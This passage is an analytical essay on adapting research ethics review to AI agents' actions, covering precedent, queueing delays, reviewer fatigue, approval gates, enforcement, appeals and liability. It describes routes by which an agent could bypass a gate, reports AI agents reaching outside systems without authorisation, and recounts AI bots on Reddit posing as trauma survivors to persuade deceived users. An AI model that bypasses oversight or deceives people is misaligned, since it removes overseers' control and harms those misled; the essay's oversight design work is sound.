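The single board would know less about each town. *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* describes the long-standing relationships and informal conversations that local boards have with researchers, which a federal board might be unable to reproduce. For the closures, the central board could set the conditions and a local reviewer could confirm the facts, such as how many patients live on the street and whether the clinic has room. This arrangement could still cause delays. The British hospitals' local checks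 were supposed to be light, but one hospital waited 535 days. A local reviewer would therefore need a short list of questions and a deadline.

Under the American rule on *Cooperative Research*, the federal agency names the single reviewing board or the lead institution proposes one. If a principal could propose the board for its own agent, it would need to find only one lenient board to get an action approved at every site. Choosing the board by lot would prevent principals from doing this.

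### Precedent

Courts limit inconsistency by following earlier decisions, and research boards could do the same. *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* finds few structured attempts to do this and none in wide use. In its own pilot, writing decision summaries that were complete, accurate, searchable and quick to produce proved harder than expected. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes a smaller version, a "decision bank" that Sunnybrook, a Canadian hospital, built from its board's past rulings. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends case summaries so that a change of members does not change the outcome, and cites an advisory group on medical records in England and Wales that already uses them.

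Precedent would be easier to apply to agents' actions in one respect, because the files could follow a fixed format that lets software find every earlier closure of similar length and patient numbers. The board could then follow those decisions or explain why this case is different, which leaves room for the discretion that Friesen and colleagues want.

Boards that follow precedent may copy an early mistake. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018) argues for publishing boards' decisions, partly to make them more consistent, but says in a note that agreement among many decision-makers is evidence of truth only if each is more likely to be right than wrong and judges independently. If boards follow one another, 50 approvals may be no stronger evidence than the first alone. A precedent should therefore lapse after a few years, or as soon as an action that relied on it harms somebody, and the board should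 then consider the question afresh.

### Shared test cases and scores

A regulator could easily copy the English exercises by sending the same file to several review boards every few months and comparing their answers. Committees in England knew that two of the cases were exercises, and some seem to have tried too hard while others said surprisingly little, so the test files should look like ordinary ones. Comparing the boards' answers would reveal disagreements but not errors that all the boards make. Including some past closures with known outcomes, but leaving those outcomes out of the files, would help detect these shared errors.

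Repeated review of the same file is a better test of consistency for AI reviewers than for human boards, which would remember the case. A tester can give a model the file a hundred times, in different orders and with different wording, and count how often the verdict changes.

Trace and Kolstoe also propose scoring each committee by the share of its points that more than half the committees raised. The average score was 0.23 for the herbal medicine study, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the premature babies. Only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5.

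The score is a seriously flawed measure of quality because it rewards conformity. A committee that raised every common concern and also noticed a fatal danger that all the others had missed would score lower for noticing it. Trace and Kolstoe treat a low score within an exercise as a possible reason for training, but a review board's regulator would first have to read what the low-scoring board said.

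Boards could score the case instead of the reviewers, using a form that makes them record how many people are at risk, how bad the worst outcome is and whether anybody can undo it. But committees using the HRA's ten-topic template put comments under the wrong headings and still raised different concerns. A form also doesn't settle how much risk is too much, which Turan's personas disagreed about. Boards could agree on limits in advance for the most serious harms, for example that no closure may go ahead without an alternative supply if the chance of a death exceeds 1 in 1,000. Below that limit they could keep their discretion and give reasons. Every board would then require the bypass pipe for the planned closure of the water main, which has a 2% chance of a death.

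## Delay and overloaded reviewers

Requiring the utility to lay a bypass pipe helps nobody until a reviewer reads the file, and the faulty valve remains just as dangerous in the meantime. Researchers have complained for decades that ethics boards are slow, and some universities have measured how long each stage of review takes.

### What slows research boards

Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, studied 807 drug and medical device trials submitted and approved in 2014 at five University of California campuses. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where more of the staff were professionally certified in the work.

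Reviews by other offices added to the delay. A trial may also need a biosafety review, a scientific review, or an analysis of which treatments Medicare will pay for. At three campuses, 15% of trials needed three or more of these extra reviews, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half of the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. All five campuses follow the same university policies, so Caligiuri and colleagues suspect the campuses interpret them differently.

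A few committees also caused much of the delay. Three of the 15 handled 30% of the studies but produced 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews. Their median review time was 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other 12.

Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues (2018), in *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*, found the cause of one such difference at the San Diego campus. One committee took a median of 53 days to review late-stage trials with commercial sponsors, significantly longer than the others, because it was repeating a scientific review that the FDA had already done, on protocols that nobody could change. The university gave the chairs of the slowest committees more training and showed them each committee's times, and the difference disappeared.

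Applicants cause delay too. At San Diego, studies that only observed people or examined old records took longer to approve than trials of treatments, which were riskier. Researchers often asked for an exemption or an expedited review when the study needed the full board, and 63% of these applications described the study as a clinical trial. An agent that filed its plans under the wrong level of review would cause similar delays many times a day.

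*IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes an Irish study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities, which needed approval from 48 boards for its fourth round. Forty-two approved it within 13 weeks, and the other six took 21 to 47 weeks. The team exchanged 326 calls and emails with the boards, 70 of them with a single board, and none of the 48 asked for a change to the protocol. The paper also cites a delay of six to eight months from an earlier Australian study. The Irish boards already knew the project, and most accepted the university's approval with a covering letter, so a new study might have waited longer.

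Expedited ethics review is not always faster. *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* covers 16 studies from the COVID-19 pandemic, for which ethics review took a median of 50 days. Twelve teams used an expedited procedure, but it did not shorten the wait. Among other things, the teams blamed how often the boards met and the boards' unfamiliarity with this kind of research.

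Centralising approval may not shorten delays much either. According to *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study*, approval took a median of one month in countries with a central process and two months in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Feedback looks more promising. Caligiuri and colleagues sent the boards' directors monthly reports, and the median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the study included only trials approved by the end of December. If the quarters refer to submission dates, a trial submitted in September could count only if it was approved in less than four months. Caligiuri and colleagues also did not measure whether the boards made good decisions, and they point out that a rapid review isn't necessarily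 a good one.

### Whether delay costs lives

The American law professor Carl Schneider argues in *The Censor's Hand* that slow ethics boards kill more people than they protect. Simon Whitney, an American doctor and lawyer who once sat on Stanford's board, makes the same argument in *From Oversight to Overkill*.

The Incidental Economist's *Should IRBs be dismantled?*, a post by a colleague and friend of Schneider's, summarises his argument that research is rarely dangerous and that sick people are, if anything, safer in a study than outside one, so boards can prevent only a modest amount of harm. Lawsuits, funders and professional penalties would still restrain researchers without the boards. Delay, however, harms everyone who would have benefited from the results. Schneider concludes that the boards cause thousands of deaths a year and that America should abolish them.

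*The Python's Embrace* (Whitney, 2012) describes a trial of breathing support for premature babies that took 48 months to recruit its subjects because 18 boards insisted on consent for treatments that doctors routinely used without it. If the trial had included three-quarters of the eligible babies it missed, recruitment would have taken 18 months. During the delay, doctors knew less than they could have about how to keep such babies alive.

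The critics' best-known example is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in patients having heart attacks. According to an Astral Codex Ten review of Whitney's book, British doctors used their own judgement about how to ask for consent. In the American part of the trial, Harvard's board required patients in the middle of a heart attack to sign a four-page form that listed every possible risk, including the taste of aspirin. Relative to population, the United States recruited patients about a hundred times more slowly than Britain. The trial eventually showed that the two drugs together nearly halved deaths.

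Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out how Whitney and Schneider estimated the cost. They multiplied four numbers:

19,633 patients a month × 5.6 lives saved per 100 patients × 8 months of delay × 75% of patients treated = 6,538 lives

Multiplying the printed factors gives about 6,597, and the difference is presumably due to rounding. The estimate is less precise than it looks. Astral Codex Ten puts the delay at six months and the deaths at about 6,000, while City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* reports estimates from 3,600 to 10,000.

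Whitney wrote in 2012 that no defender of the boards had shown this charge to be mistaken. One of the three parts of Hunter's reply is that at least some, and perhaps most, of the ISIS-2 delay came from legitimate ethical requirements such as informed consent, which researchers owe their patients whether or not a board exists. This is a good reason not to blame the board for the whole delay, but it doesn't justify a four-page form. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which patients who read a short form understood twice as much as those who read a long one.

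Hunter also argues that ISIS-2 is unrepresentative, because many trials show that a treatment doesn't work, and delaying those trials causes no deaths. So we can't estimate the total harm from delay by multiplying the 6,538 by the number of trials. But a board doesn't know in advance which trials will succeed, so even a small chance of delaying an important one is still a reason to avoid slow review.

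Hunter's last argument is that researchers work on something else while they wait, so delay hardly reduces the total amount of research. That is convincing for a laboratory with a backlog of projects, which can apply for approval of the next project while running the current one. It is less convincing for an urgent trial, because other work doesn't bring the trial's results any sooner. Hunter accepts that unjustified delay may cause some deaths, and he wants to abolish repeated review by several committees.

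The boards' benefits are equally hard to count. According to Astral Codex Ten, Whitney found five people who had died unexpectedly in research over 25 years. Those deaths occurred with the boards in place, so we can't tell from them how many deaths the boards prevented. The review's estimate that delays kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year is its author's own low-confidence guess.

In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) argues that regulators try harder to prevent visible harm, such as a patient injured in a trial, than invisible harm, such as a patient who dies before a treatment arrives. Tsan replied that Pearce had no data showing that boards delay trials. In *Responses to Commentaries*, Pearce (2026) cites a project called "Real-Time IRB" that cut review time from 63 days to 18.8. This is good evidence that boards can work faster, but it doesn't show how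 many people died because of slower reviews.

A review board for AI agents would face the same bias. People would blame the board if it approved a closure and a dialysis patient died, but if it took a month to decide and the faulty valve failed in the third week, they would probably blame the valve rather than the delay.

Faster review can lead to deaths too. Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended* reports two economists' estimate that an FDA programme to speed up the review of new drugs brought benefits of $18 billion to $31 billion but led to the loss of 55,600 years of life. They thought the benefits outweighed the loss, but the people who lost those years may not have been the ones who benefited.

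### Why a busy board is a slow board

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a little extra work can cause a lot of extra delay. In the simplest model, the average time in days from submission to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of cases the board can decide in a day and arrivals is the number it receives. The model assumes that cases arrive at random, that some take longer than others, and that the board handles them one at a time in order. For a board that can decide ten cases a day, it gives these results:

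| Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A board with enough capacity for every case can still have a queue because cases arrive unevenly. The board cannot save spare hours from a quiet morning for later. When six cases arrive together in the afternoon, a board that is almost fully occupied has little free time to catch up.

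The San Diego figures fit this pattern. Between 2013 and 2016, new applications per member of staff rose about 4%, from 69 to 72 a year, while the median time for administrative review rose from 13 days to 25. The formula would predict this near doubling if each person could handle about 75 applications a year. Fontanesi and colleagues did not measure capacity, and other changes may have contributed. Applicants also withdrew 43 applications in 2014, up from 9 the year before, largely because commercial studies had missed their deadlines.

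A long enough queue can make review not worthwhile. In the earlier invented figures for the planned closure, review prevented $60,000 of expected harm and cost $6,900 before any waiting. Each hour of waiting cost another $500, so review was worthwhile only if the decision came within about 106 hours, or 4.4 days. A board that can decide ten cases a day takes that long on average when about 9.8 cases arrive each day. Other people's cases alone can therefore make review of the closure too slow to be worthwhile.

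The remedy is to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle, which costs little compared with the delay it prevents. If the $750,000-a-year on-call rota can decide ten cases a day, each case costs $216 and takes two days on average when 9.5 arrive daily. When 8 arrive daily, each costs $257 and takes half a day. The extra $41 per case saves 36 hours, which would be worth $18,000 to the utility.

Real boards also make cases wait for the next meeting. If a board meets monthly, a case waits about two weeks on average before members discuss it, even if it is the only one on the agenda. Caligiuri and colleagues found shorter approval times where committees met more often.

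### A reviewer who gets tired

The queue formula assumes that reviewers give the hundredth case as much attention as the first. Turan, whose simulated reviewers disagreed about 125 actions by coding agents, used the same actions to model one reviewer who gets tired.

A guard, software that combines fixed rules with a language model, scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a chosen threshold and escalates the rest to the reviewer. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run.

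The reviewer's reliability is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when she sees it. It stays at 1 for the first C cases, where C is her capacity, then falls by 0.02 with each further case until it reaches 0.2:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (cases beyond C)

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases. Her catch rate falls to 80% by the 35th case and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

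A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low or because the reviewer was too tired to notice it. With a lower threshold, the guard misses fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer has more to check and misses more. Turan tried different thresholds to find what share of actions to escalate so that the least danger got through.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
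|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% lets about 35 through. Turan found that escalating nearly everything gave the lowest total penalty when the reviewer made no mistakes and a missed action of the worst kind was penalized 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. A designer who assumed a tireless reviewer would therefore have chosen that policy.

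Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the model shows what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. The 125 actions are a small set, and one author labelled them. The model also assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect and never rests. The falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers suggests that real reviewers do tire, but those testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start. The percentages are therefore poor predictions for a real approval gate. The model does show that extra escalations can do harm if reviewers tire, and that a designer needs to know how quickly they do.

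The problem matters most for an on-call reviewer, who might see many small cases in a row. A convened board that hears six plans in a day is unlikely to reach its 25th case, though its members may still tire by the end of the afternoon.

### Fewer and better escalations

Raising the threshold for review sends reviewers fewer cases, but it only replaces some of their mistakes with the guard's. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 and the guard together missed 42% of the danger, even at the best share of cases sent for review. Standing approval is a safer way to reduce the number of cases, because the board examines a class of action before anyone stops looking at individual cases.

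The order in which the reviewer reads the cases also matters. If the guard could put all 83 dangerous actions first, Turan's formula implies that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 37% of them, even if she then had to read all 125 cases. No guard ranks actions that well, but an imperfect ranking should still work better than order of arrival, because the reviewer would spend her best hours on the cases most likely to need them.

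Boards can also avoid repeating reviews that others have already done. The San Diego committee lost weeks by repeating the FDA's review. A review board for the water main could accept a pressure calculation that an independent engineer had already checked, but it should not accept the utility's own calculation without an independent check.

Software could return incomplete files at once. If a closure plan omits the number of dialysis patients, the agent can find out in minutes, without a reviewer opening the file. Software could also predict which cases will be slow. Fontanesi and colleagues trained a model on old applications, and it identified 88% of the unusually slow administrative reviews and 93% of the slow committee reviews among 3,828 later protocols. They suggest a separate process for such cases, so that they do not delay simple ones. They do not report how many ordinary applications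 the model flagged by mistake, and too many would overload the separate process.

### Rotating reviewers

In Turan's model, five reviewers who can each handle 25 actions could share the 125 actions and never tire, so they would catch every dangerous one. Real reviewers would do worse because they make mistakes even when fresh, and the rotation would cost up to five times as much. Rotation would help only if the guard counted each person's cases and stopped sending more at the limit. Ending shifts at a set time wouldn't limit the number of cases, because a reviewer might see 10 one night and 90 the next.

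Sharing reviewers also shortens queues. If two boards can each decide 10 cases a day and each receives 9.5, the average case takes two days. If they combine their staff and queues, they can decide 20 cases a day and receive 19, and the average case takes about one day. The time falls because one board's reviewers no longer sit idle while the other has a backlog.

Rotation can make decisions less consistent, since reviewers may accept different levels of risk. An agent's second closure might also go to a reviewer who doesn't know about the first. A shared log of recent decisions would help, but reading it would use some of the attention that rotation was meant to save.

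### Deadlines and silence

British research ethics committees must give an opinion within 60 days of submission, and according to *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* they consistently meet this target. But the target doesn't cover the hospitals' own checks, which took up to 535 days in the brain-injury study.

Applicants also account for part of the wait. Hunter reports that applications in New South Wales averaged 77 days in review in 2012, of which 45 were with the committee and 32 with the researchers, presumably while they made changes. An AI agent could answer a board's questions much faster, so the board's time would make up a larger share of the total.

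A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the board misses it. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, the dialysis patients are protected from the closure, but the board can block any plan by ignoring it, without giving a reason. Late approval can have the same effect as refusal. In *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, a consultant describes a hospital that waited so long for approval to join an international trial that the trial was about to close, and the hospital withdrew.

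If silence means approval, the board has a strong reason to be prompt, but the protection is weakest when the board is busiest. In the simple queue with ten decisions a day, about 2% of cases take longer than two days when 8 arrive daily, and 37% do when 9.5 arrive. Under a two-day deadline, many plans would then go ahead unread, though the share would be somewhat below 37% because lapsed cases would leave the queue and shorten it for the rest. A principal could also exploit the rule by filing dozens of plans on a Friday afternoon.

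If the board misses its deadline for reviewing a high-risk action, the action should not count as approved. The case could instead go to a standby reviewer with the power to decide it, and the action would stay on hold until she did. The board would record the case as undecided rather than refused, so that another board reading the register of refusals would not mistake a backlog for a judgement about the plan. It would also publish how often it missed its deadlines, since a steady rise would show that it was running out of capacity.

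Silence could count as approval for minor actions, where money can make up for any harm. For example, if one board member doesn't respond within a day to a request to shut off service to 12 homes for two hours, and none of the homes has a dialysis patient, the utility could go ahead and report the shutoff afterwards.

The deadline should depend on how much harm a delay would do. A two-day limit for every case would be too long for a burst main and needlessly short for a repair the utility plans to make in the spring. The applicant could propose a date and explain it, but the board would have to check the reason, or applicants would mark every file urgent.

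### Continuing with the rest of the task

An agent can keep working on other tasks while one action waits for review. The utility's agent could order the new valve, find a crew, and ask the dialysis clinic about free places before the board decides on the closure. If the valve takes five days to arrive and the board takes two, review doesn't lengthen the job. In the break-even test, the cost of each hour of waiting would fall to nearly zero.

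Hunter's researchers gain in the same way by working on other projects while they wait for approval. The American vaccine programme also gained this way during the pandemic. Pearce attributes much of its speed to running trials, manufacturing and procurement in parallel, with the government paying to expand production and promising to buy the vaccines.

Preparing for an action while the board reviews it is risky because the board may say no. If it refuses the closure, the utility may own a valve that it cannot install and owe the crew a cancellation fee. That is acceptable when the utility bears the loss, but some preparations affect other people. If the agent tells 420 homes that their water will be off on Tuesday, some residents will make arrangements for a closure that may never happen, and a patient might give up her usual place at a clinic.

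The agent therefore needs to know which steps depend on the decision. It could go ahead with a step that places no burden on a third party and would be useful or easy to cancel whatever the board decided. For example, it could order a standard valve, because the utility can use it elsewhere, but it should not drain the main in advance. Maria's agent could likewise compare hotels for the new week and reserve a room with free cancellation while her sister considered the change of flight, but it should not pay for a room that would be useful only if her sister agreed.

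Preparing for an action before it is approved can also put pressure on the reviewer. By the time the board reads the file, the crew may be standing in the street and the utility may have spent $30,000, which makes refusal look wasteful. Research boards avoid some of this pressure because enrolment cannot begin before approval. A board reviewing AI agents' actions could tell its members to ignore money that the principal chose to spend before the decision, and could cap that spending.

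With the burst main, partial continuation lets the agent phone the clinic and call out a crew while the reviewer reads, but the flooding continues until somebody closes the valves.

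## Enforcement, appeal and evidence that review works

If the board refuses the closure while the crew is standing in the street, something has to stop the crew and the agent from going ahead. Research ethics boards can't physically stop a study. Researchers obey them because they can lose their funding and their right to do research if they run an unapproved study. The federal advisory committee SACHRP (2023) describes the main penalties. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the boards, can suspend the assurance that an institution gives the government, and can debar institutions and researchers. The FDA can disqualify researchers and boards from the research it regulates. The board itself can suspend a study.

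Apart from the board's power to suspend, these measures punish breaches that somebody has already noticed. A researcher could still start an unapproved study, whereas an approval gate can hold an AI agent's action until the board decides.

### An approval gate outside the agent's reach

Tallam's five-plane architecture includes an operation that does this. The reasoning plane decides whether an action may go ahead, and the other four planes enforce the decision by controlling network connections, the agent's identity and permissions, the machine it runs on, and the data it can read. One of the reasoning plane's six operations, "escalate", saves the agent's state, sends the case to a higher authority and suspends the agent until the authority answers. The authority can accept, reject or change the plan, or narrow the agent's permissions, so the board could return the closure with a bypass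 pipe added.

Tallam's "pause" and "defer" operations can have time limits. "Escalate" has none in its definition, so the action stays on hold if the reviewer doesn't respond, which is right for a high-risk action. But "escalate" suspends the whole agent, so a designer who wanted the utility's agent to keep ordering parts would have to make the closure a separate task.

The gate has to act before the system sends the command to the valve. Tallam calls the moment of sending the action commit and treats it as the last point at which software can stop an action without compensating for its effects. After that, the system can only roll back, by returning to a saved state and running any available compensating actions, such as reopening a valve.

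Tallam's design protects the gate from the agent but not necessarily from the agent's principal. The higher authority can be a person, another agent with more authority or an outside workflow, so the utility's own manager would satisfy the definition. The utility might also own the software and be able to change its settings. It would be safer to build the control into the valve, so that its controller accepted an agent's command only with a digital signature that the board alone could produce, valid for the named valves and hours. A regulator would have to require this, and somebody would have to pay to fit it to old equipment. A crew could still close the valve by hand, so the utility would need to face a fine for doing that without approval.

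### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich went ahead with a study after their ethics committee had raised serious concerns about it. They ran dozens of AI bots on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, some of the bots claimed to be rape survivors or to work with trauma patients. To make the bots more persuasive, a separate AI model read users' posting histories and guessed their age, race, gender, location and politics. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent. The users, the forum's moderators and Reddit did not know about the experiment until it was over.

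The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the application in April 2024. It covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo reports that only one of the four involved AI bots.

The university told 404 Media that the committee had considered this study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform the participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that such assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding" and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. Reddit's chief lawyer said the experiment had broken Reddit's user agreement and the forum's rules.

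The committee's advice did not bind the researchers because Swiss law did not require a review. Under the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018), research on diseases or on the structure and functioning of the human body needs prior approval from a cantonal commission. Other research needs a review only in certain cases, such as when a funder or publisher asks for one. The policy notes that deceiving people or studying them without their knowledge can harm them. Even so, a study that secretly tries to change strangers' opinions does not need binding approval, although one that collects saliva to study a disease does.

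After the news broke, the university at first stood by its approval of the study and said that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and said it was considering legal action. The researchers decided not to publish their results. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The university promised an investigation but does not appear to have published the outcome.

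The faculty has since issued a guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). Under it, the committee does not register studies that have already begun, and researchers who collect data covertly must afterwards get written consent from the people concerned. It is unclear whether either rule is new. The guide does not mention coordinating with online communities, and it lets researchers decide whether a change to a registered group of studies needs a new application.

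A bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) compares the Reddit forum to a school, where a researcher would ask the administration before starting. The moderators should have had the same chance to refuse. AI agents also act in systems that other people run, such as an airline's booking system or a hospital's network. Those operators could require their own approval, which would still work if the agent's principal ignored its review board. But they would need to know they were dealing with an agent, which Reddit did not know.

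### Actions that nobody submits

A board can review only the actions brought before it, so better reviewers make no difference to actions it never sees. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that several AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026.

Tallam writes that existing controls mostly act at the moment of commit, when the software has the least information about what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent's intentions are clearest earlier, when it forms its plan, but most current agent software gives a controller little opportunity to intervene then. A board that wants to review whole plans would therefore need changes to the agents as well as a gate.

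The gate must also cover every route to the outside world. If the utility's agent needs approval to command a valve but can freely email a contractor who will close it, the agent can bypass review. A safer default is to block every connection that the gate does not control and open new ones as the work requires, though this slows the agent's ordinary work.

Somebody outside the utility could also compare the valves' own logs with the board's list of approvals. If a closure appeared only in the logs, an inspector could find out whether it was done manually or bypassed the board. This works for the utility's own valves, but if an agent changed something on another organisation's system, only that organisation might have the record. The board would therefore need a way to receive reports from outsiders.

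### Checks on approved actions

Research ethics boards monitor many studies after approving them, and a board reviewing AI agents' actions would need to do the same. Software could check every closure against its conditions, such as which valves moved and for how long, but only a call to the patient or the clinic can establish whether a patient missed a treatment. Suppose the utility makes 500 small closures a year under a standing approval, and 10 of them leave a patient without treatment. If the board's staff followed up a random 50, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10. Finding one would be reason enough to suspend the approval and examine the other 450 closures.

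The checker needs evidence that differs from the agent's. Shi and DiFranzo found a clearly independent checker in only 4 of their 63 documents. They did not count a second run of the same model as independent in itself, because it may share the agent's blind spots and rely on the same incomplete record. They want developers to disclose who checks, what evidence the checker receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens when a check fails.

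A board should also report the breaches that principals admit to. SACHRP notes that public inspection records in research leave out problems that an institution reports and corrects without an inspection. A review board that published only its own inspectors' findings would also give a misleading picture.

### Appeals by principals and by the people affected

American researchers can respond to a board's reasons for refusing a study, but no official at their institution can overrule the refusal. At Zurich, researchers can redesign and resubmit a refused project, and under the university's policy an appeal is also possible "in principle".

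If the board refuses a harmless plan, the principal deserves a second hearing. But if an appeal panel reviewed every refused plan from scratch, harmful plans would get another chance of approval, just as they would at a second board. The panel should therefore hear only appeals that identify a new fact or a specific error, and it should see the board's reasons before deciding.

The people at risk need a way to appeal against approvals, because those are the decisions that can hurt them. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear route for challenging an action in only one of their 63 documents, which was about AI design in general rather than a working agent. They suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only what the agent did, whose authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. Without an identifier for the action, the person can't tell the organisation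 what to look up.

The notice to each home about the water main could include a reference number and the board's telephone number. Before the cancellation, Maria's sister could receive a message that names the booking and gives her until the evening to object. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) already tells researchers to list the ethics committee's contact details on consent forms as a place to complain. But this doesn't help people who never receive a form, such as the Reddit users.

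An objection should not always stop the action, since that would give every household a veto. If an objector, such as a dialysis patient whose clinic place is no longer available, faces serious harm, the board could suspend the closure until it settles that case. It could record the other objections and deal with them afterwards, with compensation where the utility broke its promises.

### Who pays when an approved action does harm

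Suppose the board approves the closure and a patient dies. The utility says the board approved its plan. The board says the file omitted the patient, the clinic says nobody asked it for an updated list, and the agent's developer says the utility configured the agent. Each may be partly right, and the patient's family may spend years working out whom to sue. Swissinfo reports similar confusion about who was responsible for the Reddit experiment, even though the committee's advice was not binding. A binding approval would give the principal a better excuse.

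The simplest remedy is to treat approval as permission, not as protection from liability. The utility would owe the family full compensation whatever the board had decided, and could then try to recover part of it from the developer or the board. The family would have to claim against only one organisation. This is close to Zurich's position, where the manager of a project stays responsible for it. It also fits Shavit and colleagues' argument that somebody should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

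It also keeps the principal careful. Suppose the utility could spend $5,000 on extra checks that would cut the chance of a death from 2% to 1%. If a death counts as a $5 million loss, the checks would prevent $50,000 of expected harm. If the utility were liable, it would save that amount in expected damages, so the checks would be worth buying. If the board's approval protected it from claims, it would save nothing and have a financial reason to skip them.

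The utility should bear the loss even if it followed every instruction and did nothing wrong, because it chose to close the main and benefits from the new valve, while the patient had no say and is least able to bear the loss.

The board's own liability is harder to settle. A board that had to pay for every harmful approval but not for mistaken refusals would refuse too much, especially since people already tend to blame boards more for approvals than for delays. A reasonable compromise would make the board's organisation pay when the board ignored evidence it had, such as a warning from the clinic, and protect individual members who made honest mistakes.

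### Whether research review works

Enforcement is worthwhile only if the decisions it enforces protect people. The GAO counted about 2,300 research boards in the United States, and they receive very little inspection. OHRP officials aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, they would need 450 years to visit each of the roughly 1,800 organisations that run boards. The FDA did far more, averaging 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021.

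GAO recommended that the FDA and OHRP assess each year whether they inspect enough boards. The FDA later calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times its current number. It also found that independent boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years and to set no fixed schedule for the others. OHRP had not completed its assessment by December 2025, and HHS said that staff cuts would affect OHRP's progress.

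More inspections would not show whether the boards protect anyone. SACHRP explains that inspectors tend to check things that are easy to verify, such as whether enough members attended or whether a consent form lacks a required element. They are unlikely to conclude that a board misjudged a study's risks, so a board could pass every inspection and still approve dangerous research.

GAO also asked HHS to bring experts together to find ways of measuring how well boards protect people. In October 2023 SACHRP recommended relying on inspections, accreditation and training for now, while acknowledging that these are only "proxies for quality and effectiveness", and called for grants to develop better measures. In October 2024 an expert panel discussed four approaches at a public meeting. HHS adopted none of them, and the government still has no accepted measure of whether the boards work. GAO nevertheless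 closed its recommendation as implemented because the agencies had consulted the experts.

SACHRP doubts that anyone could easily measure whether research ethics boards work. Abuses of the kind that led to the boards seem to have become rarer, but better training for researchers and greater openness in medicine may also explain the change. It is hard to separate the boards' effect from these causes without a randomised trial. An injury in a study does not prove that the board failed, because boards approve research with reasonable risks and some of those risks will lead to harm. SACHRP also warns that any single measure could distort the boards' behaviour, much as performance targets lead schools to teach to the test.

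AEREO, a research consortium, says on a University of Pennsylvania page that researchers have studied the burdens of ethics review thoroughly but its benefits very little. This is partly because harm that happened is easier to document than harm that a board prevented. The lack of evidence leaves little basis for claiming that a similar board would make AI agents safer, though it does not show that boards do no good.

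### A trial of action review

Research ethics boards are nearly universal, so researchers have little to compare them with. Review of AI agents' actions would be easier to study, because agents take many similar actions and software can randomly assign each action to a different kind of review.

A trial could compare three groups. In the first, the principal alone would approve the action, as usually happens now. In the second, the agent would also prepare a full file, but no outsider would read it before the action. In the third, an outside reviewer would read the file and could refuse the action. The second group matters because preparing the file may itself prevent much of the harm. For example, an agent that has to state how many dialysis patients live on a street may find one it had missed before any reviewer asks.

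It would be wrong to randomly withhold review from actions that could kill someone. The trial should cover only actions that principals already approve themselves and whose harm can be repaired with money, such as changes to bookings or two-hour closures of streets with no patients.

Suppose that 2% of such actions harm a third party when the principal alone approves them, and that outside review halves this to 1%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the trial would need about 2,300 actions in each group. If the harm occurred in one action in 10,000, detecting a halving would take about 470,000 actions per group, and the reviews would cost $940 million at $2,000 each. A trial of this kind therefore cannot show directly whether review prevents deaths. For the gravest harms, the best substitute is to test reviewers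 with planted cases that have known flaws, like the mock protocols GAO suggested for research boards.

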